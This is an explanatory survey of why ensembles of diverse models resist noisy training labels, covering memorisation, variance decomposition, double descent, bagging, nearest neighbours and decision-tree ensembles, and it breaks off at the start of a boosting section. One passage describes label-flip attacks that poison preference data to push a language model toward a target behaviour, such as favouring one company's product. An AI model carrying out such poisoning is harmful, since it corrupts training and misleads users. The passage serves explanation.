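# Why ensembles of diverse models can resist noisy training labels

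## Label noise, memorisation and the ways of combining models

Supervised learning trains a model on labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "ship", sums with their answers, or pairs of chatbot replies with the better one marked. Some of these labels are wrong, and researchers call such errors label noise, whatever their cause. A large neural network has enough parameters to fit the wrong labels along with the right ones. An ensemble combines the outputs or parameters of several models, called its members, into one system, and it often loses less accuracy to label noise than a single model does. Researchers still dispute why, but the competing explanations all start from how labels go wrong and what a network does with a wrong one.

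### Where wrong labels come from

*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), cites reported label error rates of 8.0% to 38.5% in real datasets. The causes it lists are labelling by paid non-experts, software that takes labels from the text around an image, cases that even specialists cannot label reliably, and deliberate tampering.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measured human labelling errors in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It had three crowd workers label each of the 50,000 training images and compared their answers with the official labels. A single worker was wrong about 18% of the time, while a majority vote of the three was wrong 9% of the time. If the workers had erred independently at that rate, the vote would have been wrong on at most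 about 8% of images, so they must have tended to mislabel the same ones.

The effect of tiredness is harder to establish. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and two of them drifted into longer runs of the same label, which looks like inattention. Working speed did not explain the fall, but the worst batches coincided with the students' deadlines. However, agreement is only a proxy for correctness, and most disagreements were between negative and neutral, where the tweets themselves were often ambiguous.

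Label noise also affects the data used to train chatbots. Developers commonly train a reward model on comparisons between answers, then use its scores of answer quality to train the language model. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran a tool that flags suspicious labels on five public datasets of such comparisons. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in one and 47.8% in another. These figures are estimates, and on matters of taste a flagged label may only reflect an unusual opinion. But people do contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median annotator in one widely used dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar prompt pairs they had rated. Some datasets use a language model as the judge instead, but Pan and colleagues note that this introduces systematic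 errors of its own.

### Kinds of label noise

The usual description of label noise is a transition matrix, whose entry T(i, j) is the probability that an example of true class i has the label j.

In the simplest case, every wrong class is equally likely. With c classes and an error rate τ, the matrix has 1 − τ on the diagonal and τ/(c − 1) everywhere else. At a 40% error rate with ten classes, a ship keeps its label with probability 0.6 and is labelled as a frog, a horse or any other particular wrong class with probability 0.044 each. A slip of the mouse produces this kind of random noise, which does not depend on the content of the picture.

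In class-dependent noise, some wrong labels are more likely than others, depending on the true class. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which people are more likely to mistake for a cat than for a fish. In the extreme form, pair noise, all the mislabelled examples of a class get the label of a single other class.

With instance-dependent noise, the probability also depends on the example x, and becomes T(i, j, x). A truck seen head-on in a blurred photograph may be mistaken for an automobile when a truck seen from the side would not. Human errors depend on the example in this way. Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters by appearance and found that the pattern of mistakes differed between clusters far more than chance would explain. They also trained the same network on the human labels and on artificial ones with an identical transition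 matrix. On their noisiest set, with about 40% of labels wrong, the human errors reduced accuracy by 9 percentage points more than the artificial ones.

Adversarial noise comes from someone who chooses which labels to change. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary annotation error and describes attacks that flip a small, chosen subset of preference pairs to push a language model towards a target behaviour. An attacker might reverse every comparison that is unfavourable to one company's product.

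When combining models, the most important distinction is between random noise and systematic noise, meaning errors that follow a pattern in the examples, so that similar examples get the same wrong label. Instance-dependent noise is systematic, and so is most tampering. Class-dependent noise falls in between, because chance decides which dogs get a wrong label, but the wrong labels tend towards the same class. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) presents the corresponding point about raters as a hypothesis, without data so far. Collecting more labels will average out the effect of stress if it disturbs each rater's judgement independently around a stable average, but it won't remove a bias if working conditions shift many raters' judgements in the same direction.

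### Memorisation

Memorisation means fitting a wrong label on a training example instead of the rule that holds for the rest. It usually happens late in training. Researchers had described this pattern by 2017, and Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) demonstrated it clearly and developed a theory of it in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. They flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random, trained a standard image network, and tracked the mislabelled images separately. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but with more training it began to predict the wrong labels.

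The reason is how strongly each example pulls on the network. Under the usual training loss, an example's pull on each class score is proportional to p − y, where p is the probability the network gives the class and y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose that, of a hundred pictures of ships, sixty have the right label and forty have labels scattered over the other nine classes.

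1. At the start the network gives every class a probability of about 0.1. Each picture pulls towards its own label with the same strength, 0.9. Sixty pull towards "ship" and only four or five towards "frog", so the network learns what ships look like.
2. Suppose it now gives "ship" a probability of 0.95 on all these pictures. The correctly labelled ones pull with a strength of only 0.05 each, about 3 in total. The forty mislabelled ones pull with a strength close to 1 each, about 40 in total.
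3. From here on the wrong labels dominate the updates. No general rule can satisfy them, because a ship labelled "frog" looks like any other ship. The network has to fit them one at a time, using whatever is peculiar to each picture, and a large network has room to do so.

Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier goes through the same stages when trained to separate two tight clusters of points in a space with nearly as many dimensions as examples, so depth is not the cause.

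Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with 40% of the labels flipped. After five passes through the data, the network still recognised the true digit in 95.7% of the mislabelled images. It began to memorise the wrong labels at about the twelfth pass and had memorised half of them by the twentieth.

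Networks that memorise wrong labels can also retain more information about the true labels than their outputs show. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, applied a simple geometric classifier to the inner layers of networks that had memorised shuffled labels. In nearly every case, at least one layer supported much better predictions of the true labels than the network's own output did. In their follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), they tracked this hidden ability through training. It peaks early, together with the network's accuracy, but then declines less than that accuracy does. In many cases they recovered part of it by editing the final layer's weights, with no further training.

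In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on four-digit addition problems, 5% of which had wrong answers. The models first gave the correct sum even where the training data had a false one, and later memorised the false one. Even then, their middle layers still computed the correct sum for many of these problems, but the last layer replaced it with the false one.

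Networks usually learn the general pattern before they memorise the exceptions, but Liu and Lu (2026) report a different order in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. They trained two-layer networks on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face), and early in training accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly faster than accuracy on the right ones. A three-layer network on MNIST showed the same order. Both experiments used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set, whereas most practical training uses small batches. Learning the pattern first is therefore a regularity of common training practice and may not hold outside it. Liu and Lu do agree with the other studies that the general rule survives in the network alongside the memorised labels. With 80% of the labels wrong, they kept only the dominant frequency in each hidden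 unit's weights and got nearly perfect accuracy on new sums.

### Two measures of damage

The first measure is the memorised fraction, the share of wrongly labelled training examples on which the model reproduces the wrong label. The second is the error rate on new, correctly labelled data. The MNIST runs of Baygorrea and Gomes show why the two can't be treated as one quantity.

| Training labels flipped | Best accuracy on new digits | Accuracy on new digits after 200 passes | Wrong labels reproduced after 200 passes |
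|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 96.2% |

The last column barely changes, while final accuracy on new digits drops from 85.5% to 20%. The addition models of Du and colleagues are a more extreme case, since they reproduced nearly all of the wrong answers in their training data and still solved new problems almost perfectly. A method can therefore improve accuracy on new data without reducing memorisation in its members, and reducing memorisation need not improve accuracy much.

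The memorised fraction is also harder to interpret when the label noise is systematic. If most blurred trucks are labelled "automobile", a model that reproduces those labels may have memorised them individually, or it may have learned a false rule that it will also apply to new trucks. The fraction can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring the model's error on new data with correct labels.

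### Three ways of combining models

Suppose three ensemble members classify a training photograph of a ship that is mislabelled "frog". Two of them give "ship" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, and both give "frog" 0.1. The third has memorised the wrong label and gives "ship" 0.2 and "frog" 0.7.

*Prediction averaging* runs every member and averages the outputs, or takes a vote. Here "ship" gets 0.5 and "frog" 0.3, and the ensemble is right. Each prediction requires a full run of every member.

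*Weight averaging* averages the members' parameters, θ = (θ₁ + … + θₖ)/k, into one model, which takes no more computation to run than a single member. The members' predictions do not determine what that model would predict, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. The average of two good networks can be useless unless the models on the straight line between them also perform well, a property called linear mode connectivity. The members may come from separate training runs or be snapshots from a single run.

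*Comparing answers* uses the ensemble's members to check the training labels. If two of three members predict a class other than the label "frog", that is a reason to drop the example, give it less weight or correct its label before training continues.

Real systems mix these ways of combining models. Liu and colleagues developed a method that trains a network to stay close to its own earlier predictions, and tested two additions to it on CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise. The method alone reached 72.5% accuracy. Taking the earlier predictions from a running average of the weights raised this to 76.5%, having two networks use each other's earlier predictions gave 73.5%, and doing both gave 80.1%. With 40% noise, the four versions ranged only from 90.8% to 93.0%. The averages influenced training in these experiments, so the gains do not cleanly show what averaging finished models would do.

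### Where diversity comes from

Combining identical models gives the same predictions as using one of them. Diversity is the extent to which members of an ensemble give different predictions on the same input. Builders can produce it by starting each member from different random weights, showing the examples in a different order, or varying the hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the size of each update or the number of passes through the data. They can also give members different features, such as colour to one and outline to another, or use different architectures.

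Training members on different data changes which labels each one sees. Bagging trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set and equal to it in size, so each member misses about 37% of the examples and about 37% of the wrong labels. Splitting the data into disjoint parts, one per member, goes further because each wrong label reaches only one member, but each member then has less data to learn from.

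Weight-space diversity, the extent to which the members' parameters differ, does not guarantee that their predictions differ. Reordering a network's hidden units together with their connections moves most of the weights but leaves every prediction the same. Two members can therefore have very different weights and still make identical mistakes.

There are four main accounts of why combining models helps against label noise. The oldest, a statistical one, is that averaging the members' predictions cancels the errors that differ between them. Another is that the errors differ enough only if the members learn from different data or different features. The third, about weight averaging, is that separate training runs learn the same rule but memorise different things, so averaging their weights keeps the rule and dilutes what they memorised. The fourth is that disagreement between members is evidence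 about which labels are wrong, and that the gain comes from removing or correcting those labels.

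## The case that averaging cancels errors that differ between models

The statistical account of prediction averaging splits each model's error into a part shared with the other models and a part of its own. The math is simplest when the models predict a number and are scored by squared error, so most of the theory is about regression.

### What disagreement is worth

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, proved an identity that holds for any set of models on any input. They called the members' spread around their average the ambiguity, so the result is known as the ambiguity decomposition. With equal weights it is:

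squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − mean squared distance of the members from their average

For example, three models estimate the age of a ten-year-old in a photograph as 9, 12 and 15. Their squared errors are 1, 4 and 25, with a mean of 10. The average estimate is 12, and the models' squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, with a mean of 6. The identity gives 10 − 6 = 4, which matches the squared error of the average estimate, (12 − 10)² = 4.

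The proof splits each member's error into its difference from the ensemble average and the error of that average. Squaring the sum of these two parts produces a cross term, and the cross terms add up to zero over the members because differences above and below an average cancel.

The average's squared error is therefore never larger than the members' mean squared error, although it can be larger than the best member's. Here the model that answered 9 had a squared error of 1. If all three had answered 12, the spread would be zero and the average would still have their shared error of two years, for a squared error of 4.

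The formula subtracts disagreement from the members' average error, but whatever makes members disagree usually makes each of them worse as well. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on 200 examples of a simple function, then tried withholding a different 40 examples from each. The ensemble's error was the same as when every network was trained on all 200. In other set-ups, it went up or down depending on the details.

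### Correlated errors

The ambiguity decomposition describes a finished set of models. Predicting what an extra member will add requires treating training as a random process. Let v be the variance of one member's prediction on some input, meaning how widely it would scatter if someone repeated the training with fresh examples, fresh label errors and fresh starting weights. Let r be the correlation between the predictions of two members. The variance of an average of K members is then:

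r·v + (1 − r)·v/K

The variance of the average is the sum of the covariances of all K² pairs of members, divided by K². The K pairs that match a member with itself contribute v each, and the other K(K − 1) pairs contribute r·v each.

If each member's prediction has variance v = 1, the average of ten members has variance 0.1 when the members are uncorrelated and 0.55 when each pair has correlation r = 0.5. Adding ninety more members at r = 0.5 only lowers the variance to 0.505, and no number of members can bring it below 0.5. Averaging also does not reduce bias, the error that would remain after averaging over every possible repetition of the training.

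Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, write the whole expected error of an ensemble of K models in the same form, as C + (M − C)/K. Here M is the expected squared error of one member, and C is the expected product of two members' errors on the same input. C includes the bias and any error from training data the members share. If they all learned from the same wrong labels, averaging can reduce only the part of the resulting error that is not in C.

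### Label noise and double descent

Random label noise raises v because chance decides which labels are wrong. If the training were repeated, different labels would be wrong, and a model that fits its labels would make different predictions. The problem is worst at an intermediate model size, even though larger models fit their labels more closely.

A straight line has two parameters. A line fitted to a hundred points passes between them, and the label errors largely cancel, but a line fitted to only two points has to go through both. If the true value is 0 everywhere, the inputs are 1 and 1.1, and the label at 1.1 is 0.5 too high, the line predicts 5 at an input of 2, which is ten times the label error. A model with many more parameters can go through both points in countless ways, and the usual training methods tend to find solutions with small weights, which vary less between and beyond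 the points.

As models grow, their error on new data can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The peak occurs near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit every label.

*Ensemble linear interpolators* (Wu and Sun, 2023) starts from an exact formula for the peak in linear regression. Let γ be the number of parameters per training example and σ² the variance of the label errors. In large problems with independent inputs, label noise adds σ²γ/(1 − γ) to the error when γ is below 1. When γ is above 1, the model fits every label with the smallest weights that do so, and the noise adds σ²/(γ − 1). Both expressions grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

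Real networks have a milder version of the peak. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained copies of a standard image network on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 training set and measured how much their predictions differed. As they widened the network, the bias fell steadily while the variance rose and then fell. With the original labels, the bias was much larger than the variance, so the test error fell throughout. When they replaced a share of the labels with random classes, the variance grew enough to produce double descent in the test error.

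### Different starting weights, same wrong labels

Two models trained on identical wrong labels can still respond to them differently. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues, 2020) calculates by how much for random-feature regression, a model simple enough to solve. The model is a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights. Training sets only the second layer, by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Drawing a new first layer stands in for restarting a real network from new weights. The true value is a linear function of the inputs, and each training label is that value plus a random error.

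Their ensemble has K members, each with its own random first layer, and all of them train on the same examples with the same label errors. The part of the ensemble's error that comes from label noise is:

noise variance = S + (V − S)/K

V is the noise variance of a single member, and S is the part shared by members with different first layers. This is the correlation formula with S in place of r·v. With invented values of V = 1.0 and S = 0.3, the ensemble's noise variance is 0.3 + 0.7/5 = 0.44 for five members and 0.314 for fifty, and it never falls below 0.3.

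Suppose one training label is much too high. Every member fits it and so predicts values that are too high for very similar inputs. This shared error contributes to S. But each member fits the label with its own random features, which also respond to unrelated inputs. On those inputs, the bad label raises some members' predictions and lowers others'. These errors contribute to V − S and cancel in the average.

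Near the interpolation threshold, averaging can cancel almost all of the damage. As the penalty shrinks to zero, V grows without limit there while S stays finite, so averaging an unlimited number of members would remove the peak entirely. In very wide models, V falls towards S, so averaging can remove little.

Label noise is one of four sources of error in the analysis. The random first layer adds variance even when the labels are perfect, and this variance shrinks as 1/K. The bias and the variance from the choice of training inputs don't shrink at all. D'Ascoli and colleagues derived the formulas with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous, but simulations with inputs of only 200 dimensions matched them closely.

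Another option is to split the data into disjoint parts, one per member. S then drops out and the noise variance becomes V/K, but V is now the variance of a model trained on fewer examples. For two very wide members, splitting the data gave a higher error than sharing it when the signal was ten times the size of the label errors, and a lower error when the signal and label errors were the same size.

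### Averaging, widening and regularising

With twice the computation, one can train two models or a single model with twice as many features. In calculations by d'Ascoli and colleagues, neither choice was always better. Doubling the features moves the interpolation threshold to twice as many training examples. With about that many examples, the wide model's error peaks and the pair of smaller models does better. With far more examples than features, the wide model does better, presumably because it can represent the true rule more closely. When both models are already very wide, the choice makes little difference.

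Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a stronger version of this last result. For random-feature models with more features than training examples and no penalty on the weights, they showed that an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model, and that a finite ensemble is with high probability close to a single model with the same total number of parameters. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) also finds little advantage over a larger single model, under different assumptions and with a well-chosen penalty. Past the threshold, then, averaging these models has mainly the same effect as using a single wider model.

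Language models trained repeatedly on the same text fit this account less well. Yang, Miao and Bordelon compared four models with one model of twice the width, using the same amount of computation and 100 million words and word pieces of web text. The four together had a prediction loss 0.16 nats (natural-logarithm units) lower per word or word piece. These networks learn their features, so the theorem does not cover them. But the experiment added no label noise, so the gain can't be attributed to cancelling the effects of wrong labels.

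d'Ascoli and colleagues got a clearer result when they compared ensembling with regularisation, meaning a penalty on large weights or any similar restraint. An infinite ensemble with almost no penalty had a lower error than a single model with the best of fifty penalties. The comparison favours the ensemble, since infinitely many members have infinitely many random features between them. Still, it agrees with a second result, that the best penalty for each member gets smaller as the ensemble grows. Sollich and Krogh had already found in *Learning with ensembles* (1995) that large ensembles of linear models do best when each member overfits somewhat. A strong penalty removes variance that averaging would have removed anyway, and it adds bias that averaging cannot remove.

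Members large enough to fit every label are not always best. When d'Ascoli and colleagues made the label errors as large as the signal, a very large ensemble had the lowest error when its members had fewer features than training examples. For small, noisy datasets, they recommend ensembles whose members cannot memorise the whole dataset.

They tested real networks on a reduced form of CIFAR-10, with ten numbers per image and two classes. They trained five-layer networks of various widths and averaged twenty of them. When they forced the weights to stay near their starting values, which makes a network behave much like a random-feature model, the ensemble's error was roughly flat beyond the interpolation threshold, as the theory predicts. When they let the weights move more, the ensemble's error dipped near the threshold and then rose with width. They did not vary the label noise, so the experiment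 tests the theory of the peak but only indirectly tests the noise formula.

### Which errors each method removes

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, studied the same kind of model and split its variance more finely, into parts due to the starting weights, the sampled inputs, the label errors and the interactions among them. An interaction is variance that arises only when two or three sources vary together. In their table of effects, "bagging" is an idealised version in which every member gets an entirely new dataset rather than a resample of one dataset.

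| Source of variance | K starting points, one dataset | K datasets, one starting point | At the interpolation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights alone | divided by K | unchanged | finite |
| Inputs alone | unchanged | divided by K | finite |
| Inputs with label errors | unchanged | divided by K | finite |
| Starting weights with inputs | divided by K | divided by K | unlimited |
| Starting weights, inputs and label errors | divided by K | divided by K | unlimited |

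Label errors contribute nothing in this model, either alone or combined with starting weights, because over all possible inputs they don't push the predictions in any consistent direction. Label noise therefore adds error only in the rows "Inputs with label errors" and "Starting weights, inputs and label errors", which correspond to S and V − S in the formula of d'Ascoli and colleagues.

The table also shows that label noise worsens the double descent peak but does not create it, because the interaction between starting weights and inputs grows without limit at the threshold even when every label is correct. D'Ascoli and colleagues traced the peak to label noise and initialisation, but they averaged over the sources of randomness in an order that counts this interaction as an effect of initialisation. Another order would count it as an effect of the sampled data. Adlam and Pennington treat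 the sources symmetrically and find that averaging over either starting weights or datasets is enough to remove the peak.

Away from the peak, training on new datasets and training from new starting points are not interchangeable. For a fixed number of models, the best ratio of datasets to starting points is the variance from inputs, with and without label errors, divided by the variance from starting weights alone. Narrow models usually gain more from new starting points, and wide ones from new datasets. More label noise favors new datasets because it affects only the numerator.

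### Bagged interpolators

New datasets are rarely available, so bagging trains each model on a resample of a single dataset. Wu and Sun analyzed this for linear regression in the limit of very many models, where each model is fitted to its resample by least squares with the smallest weights that achieve the best fit. Let θ be the share of the original examples that appear in each resample, about 0.63 for ordinary bagging, and let γ be the ratio of features to training examples. When γ is above θ, label noise with variance σ² adds σ²θ²/(γ − θ²) to the error of the bagged model.

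| Parameters per example (γ) | One model on all the data | Bagged models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.80 |
| 1.1 | 10.0 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Bagging gains nothing at γ = 0.5, because each member already has more examples than parameters and the average of their fits is as good as one fit to all the data. The gain is large near the threshold, where the error from label noise stays below 1.72σ² for the bagged model but has no upper bound for the single model.

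Averaging models trained on different resamples of the data, known as bagging, can resist wrong labels because the average no longer fits every training label exactly. Models whose resamples lack a mislabelled example predict that point from the other examples. Bagging has much the same effect on nearest-neighbour prediction, which otherwise copies the label of the closest training example.

Training each member on less data also increases bias. At γ = 2, by the same formulas, the bias is 0.58 times the strength of the true signal for the bagged model and 0.50 times for the single model. The reduction in noise outweighs this increase unless the signal is at least about nine times as strong as the label noise, so bagging helps when labels are noisy but may not when they are accurate.

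In this setting, bagging is also equivalent to regularisation. Wu and Sun proved that, with independent inputs of equal variance, the bagged model becomes identical to a single model trained with a penalty of (1 − θ)(γ/θ − 1) on squared weights, or with no penalty when γ is below θ. Using a different method, Sollich and Krogh calculated that a large ensemble of linear models, each trained on a subset of the best size, reaches exactly the lowest error that a single model with the best penalty can reach on all the data. Bagging can therefore greatly improve on a poorly tuned linear model, but not on a well-tuned one. The random-feature ensembles of d'Ascoli and colleagues could go further because they also averaged out the randomness in the models' first layers.

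The equivalence need not hold for other penalties and losses. In *Precise Asymptotics of Bagging Regularized M-estimators*, Koriyama, Patil and colleagues (2024) analysed averages of models trained on random subsets for a wide family of convex losses and penalties. Adding members never increased the expected error, and choosing the best subset size removed the peak of double descent. Tuning the subset size and the penalty together gave lower errors than tuning the penalty alone on the full data, both for the lasso, a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, and for the Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme labels. Training on subsets and averaging can therefore help even when the loss is already designed for bad labels.

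### What the models leave out

The exact formulas apply to models with fixed features, whereas real networks learn theirs. This matters for label noise because a network can change its features to fit a wrong label, while a random-feature model can only reweight its fixed features. The rising curve in the CIFAR-10 test appeared once the weights could move, which is direct evidence that the formulas stop being accurate in that case. Dern and colleagues describe random-feature models as a useful proxy that cannot fully explain neural networks.

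Most of the formulas also describe models at the end of training, although developers often stop earlier. Yang, Miao and Bordelon added training time to the random-feature theory. At the interpolation threshold, with correct labels, one member's error eventually grows with the square root of training time, while the part of the error shared by all members stays bounded. A larger ensemble can therefore be trained for longer, though for some kinds of target the best stopping time hardly changes. In their language-model experiments, averaging reduced the late rise in loss and delayed the best stopping point. This is encouraging for label noise, since networks usually memorise wrong labels late in training, but the stopping rules were derived assuming correct labels.

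The squared error of an averaged prediction is never greater than the mean squared error of the members, but this guarantee does not hold for classification error. If three members choose between two classes and each is right 40% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote is right only 35% of the time. Voting improves accuracy on inputs that members usually get right, but reduces it on inputs they usually get wrong.

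The variance argument extends to classification losses. In *Fluctuations, Bias, Variance & Ensemble of Learners*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and Refinetti (2022) developed an exact theory of ensembles for general convex losses, which covers many classification tasks, though still with fixed features. Yang, Yu and colleagues measured variance under cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, by averaging the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, and again found that variance rises and then falls with width. Yang, Miao and Bordelon showed that averaging the raw class scores reduces cross-entropy by an amount whose leading term depends on 1/K, as with squared error.

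The most restrictive assumption in the regression models is that label errors have a mean of zero and do not depend on the input, so labels are not systematically too high or too low. Errors with a consistent direction would add to the bias, which cannot be removed by averaging models trained from different starting points or on different resamples of the same data. Even for random noise, the theory gives the form of the formula but not the size of S in a real network. Measuring S requires experiments on ensemble members trained with the same wrong labels.

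## The case that members must learn from different data or features

Averaging cannot remove a mistake that all members share, so another explanation is that ensembles help because their members learn from different data or features. Some members may never see a particular wrong label, or the members may rely on different features, so that the label distorts different predictions in each. The simplest case is nearest-neighbour classification, where one can calculate the effect directly.

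### Bagged nearest neighbours

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new example the label of the closest training example. Suppose there are two classes, a random 20% of the training labels are wrong, and the training examples near the new one truly belong to its class. The classifier is then wrong whenever the closest label is wrong, which happens 20% of the time, however much training data there is.

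Ordinary bagging does not help either. About 63% of full-size resamples contain the closest example, and the members trained on them copy its label, so with many members it decides every vote. Samworth (2016), in *Peter Hall's work on high-dimensional data and classification*, notes that Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced bagging, had called the nearest-neighbour classifier stable for this reason. Averaging numerical predictions instead of voting would at least reduce the wrong label's weight to 63%.

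Smaller resamples change the result. If each member gets only m draws from the n training examples, a given example is missing from a resample with probability q ≈ e^(−m/n). The closest example decides a member's vote with probability 1 − q. The second closest decides the vote when it is present and the closest is missing, which has probability (1 − q)q, and the third closest decides the vote with probability (1 − q)q². The ensemble is therefore a weighted vote among the neighbours, in which each neighbour's weight is q times that of the next closer one.

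The closest example outweighs all the others together if 1 − q is more than one half, which happens when m/n is more than ln 2, or about 0.69. Hall and Samworth (2005), in *Properties of bagged nearest neighbour classifiers*, proved that for large training sets, bagging lowers the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier if the resamples are smaller than 69% of the data, or 50% when the draws are without replacement. With larger resamples, bagging does not change the error.

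The weights also determine the error rate in the example with 20% wrong labels and very many members, because the vote is wrong when the mislabelled neighbours hold more than half of the total weight. The effective number of neighbours in the table, (1 + q)/(1 − q), is the number of equally weighted neighbours whose vote would vary as much as the weighted vote.

| Resample size (share of the data) | Weight of the closest example | Effective number of neighbours | Approximate error on new examples |
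|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 2 | 20% |
| 69% | 50% | 3 | 20% |
| 50% | 39% | 4 | 9% |
| 20% | 18% | 10 | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 20 | 0.2% |

With resamples of 10%, the mislabelled neighbours hold 20% of the weight on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. They need more than 50% to decide the prediction, which is over three standard deviations above that average.

Small resamples can cause errors near the boundary between classes, because the vote then includes more distant neighbours that may truly belong to another class. Samworth shows that the resample size must grow without limit, while its share of the data shrinks to zero, for the error to approach its lowest possible value as the training set grows. He also finds that, when both methods are tuned to their best settings, bagging has a larger excess error than a plain vote among the k nearest neighbours in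 one dimension, the same in two, and a smaller one in three or more.

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proved a more general bound for majority votes. Suppose a classifier, retrained on fresh data, departs from its usual prediction on some input with probability π. Then a majority vote of B independently trained copies departs from that prediction with probability at most exp(−2B(½ − π)²), which is about 0.01% for π = 0.2 and 51 copies.

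The bound assumes that every copy has its own fresh dataset. Bagged members share one dataset, and Nikolaou notes that they gain less as a result. Nearest neighbours are an extreme case. If the closest label in the shared dataset is wrong, each member trained on a full-size resample is wrong with a probability of at least 63%, and adding members makes the wrong answer more likely.

### Trees under added label noise

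A decision tree classifies an example by a series of questions about its features, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above some value. A deep tree can keep splitting the data until a single mislabelled example has its own branch. Small changes to the training set can change the whole tree, so bagged trees differ more than bagged nearest-neighbour classifiers do.

Dietterich's *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (1999) compares bagging, boosting and randomisation as ways of making trees differ. Boosting trains trees in sequence and gives more weight to examples that earlier trees misclassified. Randomisation trains every tree on all the data but picks each split at random from the 20 best. The bagged and randomised ensembles had 200 trees, and the boosted ones had up to 100.

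On 33 datasets without added noise, boosting did best. Dietterich then replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in nine of the datasets with random wrong ones. The table gives the number of datasets on which the method named first was significantly better, significantly worse, or neither.

| Comparison | No added noise | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging against a single tree | 4–0–5 | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 7–0–2 |
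| Randomisation against a single tree | 5–0–4 | 5–2–2 | 4–1–4 | 5–2–2 |
| Boosting against a single tree | 6–0–3 | 3–3–3 | 2–3–4 | 3–6–0 |
| Bagging against boosting | 0–5–4 | 5–1–3 | 6–1–2 | 6–0–3 |
| Bagging against randomisation | 3–3–3 | 5–1–3 | 6–1–2 | 2–0–7 |

As the noise increased, bagging improved relative to a single tree, while boosting went from losing to the tree on none of the nine datasets to losing on six. These counts are rough, because Dietterich warns that his significance test finds too many differences, and he used the test data to choose between pruned and unpruned trees. He also added the noise before splitting off the test data, so some test labels were wrong too. But none of these problems would obviously favour bagging as the noise rises.

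Dietterich also measured how much pairs of trees agreed beyond chance. Adding noise made the bagged trees much more diverse but hardly changed the diversity of the randomised ones. His explanation is that a mislabelled example can distort a whole tree, and each bagged tree omits different examples, so different trees avoid different distortions. Each randomised tree trains on every example and keeps splitting until it has fitted every label. He did not test this explanation directly.

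Random forests combine both sources of diversity. Each tree trains on its own resample, and each split considers only a few randomly chosen features. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) bounds the error of such a forest by ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s is the strength of the trees (the correct class's average lead over the most popular wrong class in the vote) and ρ is the average correlation between trees. At s = 0.6 and ρ = 0.2 the bound is 36%, and halving the correlation halves it. Breiman expected the bound to be loose, but it shows that randomness helps only if it lowers the correlation without weakening the trees too much.

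He then changed 5% of the training labels at random on nine small datasets, repeating this 50 times on each, and recorded the relative increase in test error. AdaBoost, the standard form of boosting, made 21% more errors on average. A forest that split on single features made 2% more, and one that split on random combinations of features made 5% more. On a dataset of votes in the US Congress, AdaBoost's errors rose by 49%, while the two forests' errors rose by 6% and 5%. These relative figures can exaggerate the damage, since AdaBoost's original error on those votes was only about 5%. The results also varied between datasets, and on one dataset of proteins the errors of all three methods rose by about 8%.

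Wrong labels can even be useful when each member gets different ones. Breiman (2000), in *Randomizing Outputs to Increase Prediction Accuracy*, tested two methods that altered the training outputs separately for each member, one of them by flipping class labels. Both consistently did better than bagging. The flips made each member worse, but because they differed between members, the vote could cancel their effects. This suggests that wrong labels do lasting damage to an ensemble when its members share them.

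### Why boosting concentrates on wrong labels

AdaBoost gives every training example a weight. After training a member, it raises the weights of the examples the member misclassified, then trains the next member on the reweighted data. The final prediction is a weighted vote.

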